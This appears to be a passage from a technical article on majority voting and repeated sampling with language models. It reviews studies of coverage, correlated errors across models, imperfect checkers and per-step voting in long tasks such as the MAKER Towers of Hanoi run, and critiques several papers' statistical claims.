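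Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, give an example of how much the spread of wrong answers affects a vote's accuracy. Suppose that a call is right with probability 0.3, gives no usable answer with probability 0.1 and is wrong with probability 0.6. If there is only one wrong answer, a vote over 16 calls is right 7.4 per cent of the time. With the same probabilities, but with wrong calls equally likely to give any of 32 answers, the vote is right 88.7 per cent of the time.

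In the MATH-500 answers, Llama-3.2-1B had q(x) above 1/2 on only 20 per cent of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45 per cent. So on more than half of the problems that the vote got right, most calls were wrong. On the other 55 per cent of problems, adding calls made the vote more likely to return a wrong answer. The model still gave the right answer at least once on many of these, since coverage with 256 calls was 88 per cent.

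### Measurements on mathematics and science questions

The gap between coverage and voting became widely known in 2024 through *Large Language Monkeys*, in which Bradley Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem. They reported that coverage kept rising over the whole range, while majority voting levelled off after a few hundred answers. Li and Li later reanalysed the published answers and found that on competition mathematics, the coverage of Llama-3-70B rose from 80.0 per cent with 16 answers to 95.2 per cent with 1,024, while the accuracy of a plurality vote stayed near 60 per cent.

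Li and Li also asked when a right answer that has already appeared loses the vote. In their own experiments, with 16 calls and models of up to about four billion parameters, 81 to 98 per cent of the right answers that lost had first appeared while they could still win. They usually lost because later calls added votes to a wrong answer.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affected accuracy on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Bahuguna drew 64 answers per question at temperature 0.7 from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the accuracy of a 64-call vote with that of a single call. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent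 for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama.

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. If the right answer isn't the most common, q(x) is at most 1/2, so voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 50 percentage points. If the right answer is the most common of four, q(x) can be as low as 1/4, so voting can raise accuracy by up to 75 points. In Bahuguna's results, the largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

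The percentages of harmed questions include questions with only a very small loss. Llama's single-call accuracy is also barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the result for Qwen is more informative. But Bahuguna fixed the hypothesis after looking at 47 of the questions and then tested it on the other 151, where the rates were 60.3 and 65.6 per cent. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to which questions Bahuguna looked at first.

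Voting can do much better with stronger models. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, studied 11 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, including several trained to reason at length. They drew at least 80 answers per problem and used them to estimate the accuracy a plurality vote would reach with unlimited calls. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, this estimate was 90.0 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 73.0 per cent for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2. They left out answers that their software couldn't read, which favors some of the weaker models. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy was still rising between 10 and 100 calls on all four benchmarks.

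The percentages below compare single-call accuracy, vote accuracy and coverage for several models. The vote accuracies for GPT-4.1 are calculated from the number of batches in which Zhang and colleagues found that the most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Questions | One call | Vote | Coverage | Calls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH-500 | 27 | 45 | 88 | 256 | Bay and Yearick |
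| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 77 | 87 | 100 | 10,000 | Bay and Yearick |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93 | 97 | 100 | 10,000 | Bay and Yearick |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 34.2 | 36.9 | – | 64 | Bahuguna |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA Diamond | 47.4 | 48.0 | – | 50 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 12.3 | 16.7 | – | 50 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-122B | AIME | 22.2 | 26.6 | – | 32 | Zhang and colleagues |

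Voting raises the average in every row, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4.1 on the science questions. No row comes close to the negligible error that an algorithm with a fixed gap on every input would reach after a few hundred runs.

### When the model always gives the same answer

Taking a vote among the answers from repeated calls changes little when the model gives nearly the same answers each time. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic. They took respondents from a large American election survey who had reported voting for one of the two main candidates in 2012, 2016 or 2020. In five separate calls per respondent at temperature 0.7, they gave the model the person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked how the person had voted.

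Claude predicted the same vote in all five calls for 99.3 to 99.6 per cent of the respondents, depending on the election. Taking the majority of five calls could therefore change the prediction for fewer than 1 per cent of respondents, although about 15 per cent of the predictions for 2020 were wrong. This is close to the second set in the earlier table, where q(x) is always 0 or 1. Llama-3.1-8B varied more, with all five calls agreeing for 84 to 90 per cent of the respondents.

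Some of these errors are unavoidable because two people with the same profile can vote differently. Such errors should roughly cancel when the predictions are added up over a large group, but many of the errors didn't. Claude put the Democratic share among men 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points too low in all three elections. Qi and colleagues also compared one call with five on the largest error for any racial or ethnic group, and found no significant difference for either model in any election.

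Bahuguna cites similar evidence about other frontier models from a study that used a different kind of repetition. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers changed the inputs without changing their meaning, 60 per cent of the errors still had a consistency score of at least 0.8. Bahuguna tried to repeat the GPQA experiment with three reasoning models but couldn't complete it on a small budget. One model wasn't available from the hosting service, and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering.

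### Stopping when the vote is settled

A vote can stop once the remaining calls can't change the winner. If 16 calls are planned, an answer with nine votes has already won. Li and Li found that stopping as soon as the result was certain saved 28 to 30 per cent of the calls in 16-call votes.

Accepting a small risk of a different outcome saves more calls. Komiyama and colleagues keep calling the model until the votes give strong enough evidence that the leading answer is the one the model would give most often. Their calculation also allows for answers that haven't appeared yet. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three calls per problem gave the same accuracy as a fixed ten, and about ten gave the same accuracy as a fixed hundred. Like the earlier rule that waits for a lead of k votes, this reduces the number of calls without raising the limit on voting's accuracy. It stops soonest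 when the model answers most consistently, even if the answer is wrong.

### Repeating until a reliable check succeeds

If a program can recognize a right answer, the one-sided rule replaces the vote, and the procedure fails only if all n calls give wrong answers, with probability (1 − q)^n. On a question with q(x) = 0.02, where a vote would normally fail, 228 calls produce at least one right answer with probability above 99 per cent. Coverage is the accuracy of this procedure averaged over a set of questions.

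Coverage approaches its limit more slowly than the formula for a single question suggests, because a few very hard questions account for most of the failures. If q(x) were 1/2 on every question, ten calls would miss the right answer on 0.1 per cent of them. If q(x) were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average would still be 1/2, but the average of (1 − q)^n would be 1/(n + 1), so ten calls would miss the right answer on 9 per cent of questions. Each further call halves the miss rate in the first case, while halving it in the second requires roughly doubling the total number of calls. Bay and Yearick show that a wide family of distributions gives a similarly slow decline. More calls don't help at all on questions with q(x) = 0.

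Some tasks have reliable checks. A proof assistant can check a formal mathematical proof, and a program can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors. Bay and Yearick point out that most tasks have no such check. A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program may receive, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers, can give a wrong answer a high score.

### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

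Suppose that a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones that the model produces. A call then yields an accepted right answer with probability q and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − q)f. If the procedure stops at the first accepted answer, that answer is right with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

| Share f of wrong answers accepted | Accuracy when q = 0.02 | Accuracy when q = 0.3 |
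|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 1 (no checking) | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The formula doesn't include the number of calls, so more calls don't make an accepted answer more reliable. They only make it more likely that some answer passes. This does harm when the model can't answer the question at all. A reliable checker would reject every answer, and the user would know that the search had failed. But if the checker passes a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time (f = 0.01), at least one wrong answer passes within 100 calls 63 per cent of the time, and within 1,000 calls almost always.

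Repeating the check on each answer can reduce f if the checker's errors come from fresh randomness, as they do in Freivalds' check. Repeating a fixed test suite does not help, because it accepts the same faulty program every time. The value of f also depends on the model, since even one wrong answer that the checker accepts can make f large if the model gives it often. If q(x) is 0.02 and the model gives such an answer 30 per cent of the time, the first accepted answer is right at most about 6 per cent of the time, even if the checker rejects every other wrong answer.

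Even a crude check can make a vote more accurate by removing wrong answers first. Li and Li gave Qwen3.5 models lists of 16 words to sort and discarded every answer that didn't contain exactly the words on the list. This check never rejects a right answer, but it misses wrong answers that have the right words in the wrong order. On 384 lists, it removed 85 per cent of the wrong votes and raised the accuracy of the plurality vote from 74.2 to 92.2 per cent.

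In an experiment by Komiyama and colleagues, a simple vote chose the right answer more often than reward models or a language model acting as judge. GPT-OSS-20B answered each AIME 2025 problem five times, and at least one answer was right 91.0 per cent of the time. A plurality vote chose the right answer 85.4 per cent of the time, and the best of the other methods did so 82.9 per cent of the time.

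The model's own confidence can't replace a checker either, at least for Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond. Bahuguna measured confidence by the margin, which is the ratio of the probability of the chosen option letter to that of the next most probable letter. Across the whole benchmark, right answers had a large margin slightly more often than wrong ones, but Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. Even answers that disagreed with the plurality typically had a margin of hundreds of millions to one, probably because the model had already settled on an option in its written reasoning.

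## Changing the prompt or the model between calls

If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question nearly every time, sampling more answers with the same prompt doesn't help. A different prompt or model may be more likely to answer correctly. Users rarely know in advance which will do better, so they often spread the calls over several prompts or models and take a vote.

### The condition a mixture has to meet

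Suppose each call picks one of several prompts at random and then samples an answer. The call's success probability on question x is the average of the prompts' success probabilities on x. If every call makes its own random choice, the calls on a given question are independent, and the Chernoff bound applies with this average as q(x). On a yes-or-no question, the vote converges on the right answer if the average is above 1/2 and on the wrong one if it is below. The same is true when each call picks a model at random.

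| Question | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

In this example, a vote over many calls with prompt A gets only question 2 right, and a vote over a mixture of all three prompts gets only question 1 right. No mixture of these prompts gets question 3 right. Mixing improves the vote's accuracy only if the chance that a call is correct rises above 1/2 on more questions than it falls below 1/2.

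Paraphrases of x all stay close to x, whereas a random self-reduction spreads its queries over all questions. A model that answers 95 per cent of all questions correctly may therefore fail on every paraphrase of x.

### Giving the voters different strategies

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested a mixture of prompts on the 50 olympiad-level problems of AIMO 3, a mathematics competition for AI systems. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times at temperature 1, using Python code, and a weighted vote chose the answer. In some runs all eight calls used the usual prompt, while in others some of the prompts told the model to try small cases first, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it.

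| Prompts for the eight calls | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Usual prompt only | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| Five usual, one of each other strategy | 40 |
| Three usual, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |

The data don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance. The 21 runs with the usual prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and each mixture had only one run. The mixtures' scores are consistent with no effect, or with a gain or loss of a problem or two. A single run can be misleading. A fourth strategy, writing code first, solved 41 problems in its first run, then 38 and 34 in the next two.

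One plausible explanation Nitarach gives for the lack of improvement is that the other strategies scored lower on their own, so using them probably reduces the average success probability on many problems. To make up for this, they would have to do much better than the usual prompt on some problems where it fails. The scores are totals over all the problems, so they don't show whether this happened.

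Nitarach's other explanation is that the calls were already uncorrelated, which left nothing for diverse prompts to improve. The evidence for it is an estimate of the correlation on each problem. If v of N calls are right and p = v/N, the estimate is

[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every v from 1 to N − 1, so eight calls always give −0.143 and three calls always give −0.5. Nitarach reports both values. The estimate therefore contains no information about the model. Even a correct estimate near zero wouldn't show whether diverse prompts help, because they are meant for problems on which one prompt fails persistently, and those failures show up only in comparisons across problems.

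Switching to a smaller model had a much larger effect than changing the prompt. With eight calls per problem, gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average over three runs.

### How often different models make the same mistake

One might expect models from different companies to fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

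| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is improbable in a multiple-choice test. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 per cent of the wrong answers and the others 15 per cent each, two models that err independently will choose the same option in 53.5 per cent of the cases where both are wrong. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. The cause doesn't matter for a vote, because the wrong votes accumulate on one option either way.

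More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. So replacing weak models with strong ones makes each vote more accurate but also makes the remaining errors harder to correct by majority vote.

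Shared errors also make it less useful to have one model check another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct. In the earlier formula for imperfect checkers, shared errors raise f, the share of wrong answers accepted.

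A hiring simulation shows the effect when one success is enough. Each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, 20 firms would all reject a given applicant with probability 0.75^20, or 0.3 per cent. In the simulation, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been poor matches for the job, so some of this agreement may have been correct.

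### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues asked 15 models 305 four-option questions at temperature 0. The models' most common answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

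The 15 models averaged 74.6 per cent, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true only in comparison with the best models. If the models had erred independently and every question had been equally hard, the vote would have been right about 98 per cent of the time.

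On 27 questions, at most three of the 15 models were right. A plurality vote can't succeed on these questions, because at least 12 votes go to the three wrong options, so one of them must get at least four. These 27 are more than half of the 48 questions that the vote missed.

At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because 15 random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75^15).

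### Correlated forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

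This measure makes forecasts look more alike than they are, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose that half the events happen and that two forecasters know nothing about them. Each answers 50 per cent plus an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The shared outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each error, and the random amount adds 0.01. The errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, although the forecasts are independent of each other and of the outcome.

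Averaging helps little when forecast errors have a correlation of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number of samples, the average of three such forecasts is only as precise as that of 1.18 independent ones. But some of the shared error comes from events that nobody could have predicted, so the correlation doesn't measure how much the models share misconceptions.

### The error floor for equally correlated models

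Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how accurate an unlimited number of correlated models can be on yes-or-no questions. All the models have the same accuracy α > 1/2. On each question, model j has a score

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j,

where U is a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that all models share, and ξ_j is an independent one for each model. U represents how easy the question is, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. A model errs when its score is below τ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This threshold gives each model an overall error rate of 1 − α.

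1. Fix the question, and so the value of U. The models now err independently, each with probability Φ((τ − √ρ · U)/√(1 − ρ)).
2. By the usual argument, the vote of many models is wrong if this probability exceeds 1/2, which happens when U is below τ/√ρ.
3. The share of questions with such a low U is the error floor, Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ).

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers can do better in this statistical model. For α = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.842. They measured an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions. Dividing −0.842 by √0.55 gives −1.135, and Φ(−1.135) is 12.8 per cent. At these values, adding more models can therefore remove less than half of the original 20 per cent error.

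| Correlation ρ of the scores | Error floor for models with 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.55 | 12.8% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

The correlation ρ is between the hidden scores and is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. At 80 per cent accuracy, ρ = 0.55 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33 between errors counted as 0 or 1. Using the error correlation in place of ρ in the formula would underestimate the floor.

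The formula also assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated, which is only roughly true. On the medical questions, models from the same family had correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 across families. Turkmen and colleagues used this difference to choose which models to combine. Their method adds the model whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer, measured on questions with known answers. Combining five models chosen this way gave an error of 16.3 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent for combining the five most accurate models.

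The best single model had an error of about 16.9 per cent, so that is a small gain for five times as many calls. A method that put more weight on avoiding redundancy did worse, with an error of around 17.3 per cent, because it chose models with only 66 or 67 per cent accuracy.

### When variation helps

Variation helps a vote if the variants fail on different questions and are similarly accurate. *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win* (Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues, 2014) gives conditions under which a diverse team becomes almost always right as it grows, and studies them with programs that play Go. In every board position, each program is biased toward certain moves. Copies of one program share this bias and differ only in their random search, so a team of copies keeps making the same mistakes however large it is.

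A team of different programs can avoid these mistakes if each program's bias in a position is drawn independently and is more likely to favor the best move than any other. Suppose there are two possible moves, a program's bias favors the better one with probability 0.65, and its vote follows its bias with probability 0.75. Its vote is then right with probability 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575. This is above 1/2 in every position, so a large enough team is almost always right. In experiments with plurality voting, teams made by changing one Go program's parameters played significantly better than teams of identical copies.

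The measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that language models don't meet the condition of independent biases. Changing a single model's prompt or temperature may not help either. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which neither change fixed the lack of variety in one model's outputs.

Combining numerical predictions can reduce error even when no answer has a majority, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) varies the examples in the prompt and takes the median of five predictions, which had a smaller error than the individual predictions. That comparison alone doesn't show whether varying the examples helped, since the median of five samples from one prompt may also have a smaller error than a single sample.

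In other successful cases, something other than a vote chose the answer. A diverse team is more likely to produce at least one good answer, and a good selector can find it even if most of the team disagrees. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a team of different models did well on 42 tasks when a judge chose among their answers. With a majority vote, the same team's win rate was 0.496, statistically indistinguishable from that of a team of identical models. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes a diverse team that found a solution Claude wouldn't normally produce, and attributes this to the models working without seeing each other's answers.

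*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a selector that compares the reasoning behind the answers. It merges the steps that solutions share into a tree, which branches where they diverge. A language model trained on examples with known answers then decides which branch has better support. On average, the method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across four arrangements of small models and four benchmarks. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the right answer in 65 per cent of cases on school mathematics and 82 per cent on competition problems. A judge that didn't use the tree was slightly less accurate than the vote in three of the four arrangements.

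A selector can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the errors a selector corrects separately from those it introduces. In tests with three open reasoning models on competition mathematics, letting another model override the vote could improve a weaker model's accuracy. But the results didn't show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

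### Different seeds and the claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims that voting can make language models reliable enough for demanding business tasks. The system splits a task into small actions, sends each action to several models and takes a vote. The paper claims that calls with a 5 per cent error rate can then achieve 3.4 errors per million actions, a manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

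The claim rests on the assumption that two calls both err with probability p², where p is the error rate of one call. Patel and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that the calls use different random seeds and temperatures. Different seeds make calls independent on a given action, but p is an average over actions, so the assumption holds only if every action is equally hard. If the calls always fail on one action in 20 and never on the others, p is 5 per cent, and any vote among the calls also has an error rate of 5 per cent.

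Patel and colleagues also consider correlated errors. They report that using different model families reduces the correlation to 0.08, and they give the following bound on the error of the vote:

(1 − ρ) × (error with independent calls) + ρ × p.

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors themselves. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than 1,000 times the claimed rate. The formula assumes that in a share ρ of cases the calls all fail together with probability p, and that in the rest they are independent, like the earlier program that sometimes reused its random bits. It isn't a bound for every kind of dependence, as we saw with pairwise independent runs.

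They nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. In their calculation, they confuse the share of cases in which calls may fail together with the share in which the calls must be independent. Solving the bound correctly for 13 calls gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

The figure of 3.4 errors per million is a target, not a count of observed errors. An appendix explains that the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula. For 13 independent calls, that formula gives about 1.0 error per million. The system starts each action with five calls rather than 13, and adds more only if they disagree too much. If each call has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, at least four of the first five are wrong about 30 times per million. If those wrong answers match, the system accepts them without further calls.

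Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error all the models share. Their reliability figures are based on the assumption that there are no such errors.

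## Voting at each step of a long chain of AI calls

An AI model that is right 99 per cent of the time is accurate enough for many single questions, but not for a long task in which every step builds on the one before. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004 per cent.

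*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this calculation is too pessimistic about long texts. Most tokens are easy to predict from their context, so whether a text is correct depends mainly on a few key tokens, and the paper expects their number to grow more slowly than the text. But the measurement it cites is that about 9 per cent of tokens are key. If that share stays constant as texts get longer, the chance of a correct text still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

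Their argument doesn't help when every step has to be right and the average error is fixed. If ten of 100 steps each fail 10 per cent of the time and the rest never fail, the average error is still 1 per cent, and the chance that all 100 are right is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent.

### How reliable each step has to be

Suppose a task has one correct sequence of s steps. The first error always happens at a state on that sequence, so the chain fails only if the procedure gives a wrong answer at one of those s states. By the union bound, the probability of failure is at most s times the largest error probability at any of these states, even if errors at different steps depend on each other. Keeping the error probability at each step below δ/s therefore keeps the probability of failure below δ. For a million steps and a 5 per cent risk of failure, δ/s is one in 20 million.

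Voting can reach such a low error because its cost depends on the target only through a logarithm. Replacing δ by δ/s in the earlier formula for a majority vote gives ln(s/δ)/(2g²) calls per step. With the rule that stops when one answer leads by k votes, the required lead is

k = ln(s/δ) / ln(q/(1 − q)),

rounded up. At q = 0.99 the ratio q/(1 − q) is 99, so each extra vote of lead allows 99 times as many steps. The table shows what a 95 per cent chance of finishing without an error requires.

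| Steps | Highest error per step | Lead required at q = 0.99 | Average calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 1 in 20 million | 4 | 4.1 |
| 100 million | 1 in 2 billion | 5 | 5.1 |

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start on one of three pegs in order of size, and the player must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

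MAKER uses separate calls for every move. Each call receives the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes that answer's position to the next step.

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of steps, then calculated the lead and the cost needed for a 95 per cent chance of a perfect solution. These are some of their results.

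| Model | Error per step | Lead required | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 1 | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none | – |

GPT-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per output token as GPT-4.1-mini, but it needs so many more votes that the whole task would cost 12 times as much. Llama-3.2-3B was never right, so no lead is enough for it. GPT-OSS-20B was cheaper than GPT-4.1-mini, but its hosting service was less reliable, so Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini with a lead of 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

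The lead needed depends heavily on the error rate of a single call. At 99 per cent accuracy, a lead of 3 gives a wrong move with probability 1/(1 + 99³), or about one in 970,000. That means about 1.1 expected errors in the whole task and a 34 per cent chance of a perfect solution. A lead of 4 reduces the expected number of errors to about 0.01. At the measured error rate of 0.22 per cent, a lead of 3 is enough to reach about 0.01 expected errors, while a lead of 2 would give about five and single calls about 2,300.

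### Malformed answers and the slowest step

These calculations assume that every step is equally hard. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found no step that both runs got wrong. This supports the assumption, but it is also statistically compatible with both runs failing on up to 0.03 per cent of steps, or about 300 steps in the full task. A single step that the model persistently gets wrong would ruin the solution.

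MAKER therefore also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. It rejects any answer longer than 750 tokens and any answer in the wrong format, including a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Roughly 10 per cent of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 per cent of shorter ones. In one example, the model mistakenly treated covered disks as free to move, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit then in force.

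Long answers were too rare to affect the average error much, but discarding them mattered because they were concentrated on certain steps. If errors had been independent and equally likely at every step, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Both were wrong on many more steps when long answers were allowed and a program tried to repair malformed answers instead of rejecting them. Stricter rejection reduced the number of these steps.

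Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. The wrong answers came from reading the list of disks on that peg from the wrong end, which made disk 14 seem to be on top, and moving disk 13 onto it. These answers gave the new position in two different ways, and MAKER counted them as different answers because it treats two answers as the same only if both the move and the position match exactly.

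This split probably helped. With three candidates, 18 votes and a final lead of 3, the right answer must have received 8 to 10 votes, and the two wrong answers together the other 8 to 10. If MAKER had compared only the moves, the right one would have led by at most two votes at that point. Later samples confirmed that the right answer was the most common, but a lead of 3 is not safe on such a step. If there is only one wrong answer and it is half as likely as the right one, it still reaches a lead of 3 first one time in nine.

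### What the puzzle supplied in advance

MAKER works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong answer at every step. On a step where the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, requiring a larger lead in the vote only makes that wrong answer more likely to win. One such step in a million would barely change the measured average error but would make the whole chain likely to fail.

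The puzzle made this condition easier to meet because the prompt contained the complete strategy, which is to move disk 1 clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Every position therefore has one right answer, and exact matching is enough to count votes. The correct sequence is also known, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate and choose k before starting. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's announcement of the result, describes MAKER as executing a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could execute the same plan, but their aim was to test how long a chain of model calls can stay free of errors.

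Dividing the task into single moves makes voting cheaper. If a call had to return 100 moves at 99 per cent accuracy each, only 37 per cent of the answers would be completely correct. The correct answer would still be the most common, because the wrong ones would differ from each other, but by Meyerson and colleagues' formula, reaching the same lead in votes would cost 2.7 times as much as with one move per call. With 1,000 moves per call, it would cost about 23,000 times as much.

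Dividing a task also requires passing information from one call to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the trade-off between using a single agent, which makes more errors as its context fills up, and using a series of fresh agents, which lose information each time one summarizes its work for the next. Anchan and Sen measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task and predicted that splitting the work into five-step pieces would work best with 20, 50 and 100 transactions. This was correct in all three cases, and the success rates were within nine percentage points of the predictions.

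A rate of information loss that is tolerable in a short chain would make MAKER fail. If 2 per cent of handoffs lost something essential, a 100-step task with 19 handoffs would avoid any such loss 68 per cent of the time, but a million handoffs would almost certainly include thousands of failures. Voting at the next step can't repair a loss, because all the calls receive the same incomplete summary. MAKER avoids the problem because the complete position fits on a few lines, but many tasks have no such short, exact description of the work so far.

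Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on multiplication in which the model had to find the decomposition. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem, and others voted on the proposals and on the solutions. As the number of votes increased, accuracy reached 100 per cent for products of five-digit numbers and 95 per cent for six-digit numbers. These problems still have a single right answer that is easy to match.

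### A shorter puzzle with harder steps

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the same method can fail on a much shorter task. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces face each other on a row of 2n + 1 cells, with one empty cell between them, and the two colors have to change places. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. Again the prompt contained the strategy, and each call made one move.

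With a lead of 3 at each step, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of attempts for n = 11, 16 per cent for n = 12 and none for n = 13. It made almost no errors on most steps, but from n = 12 on, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8 per cent on every step.

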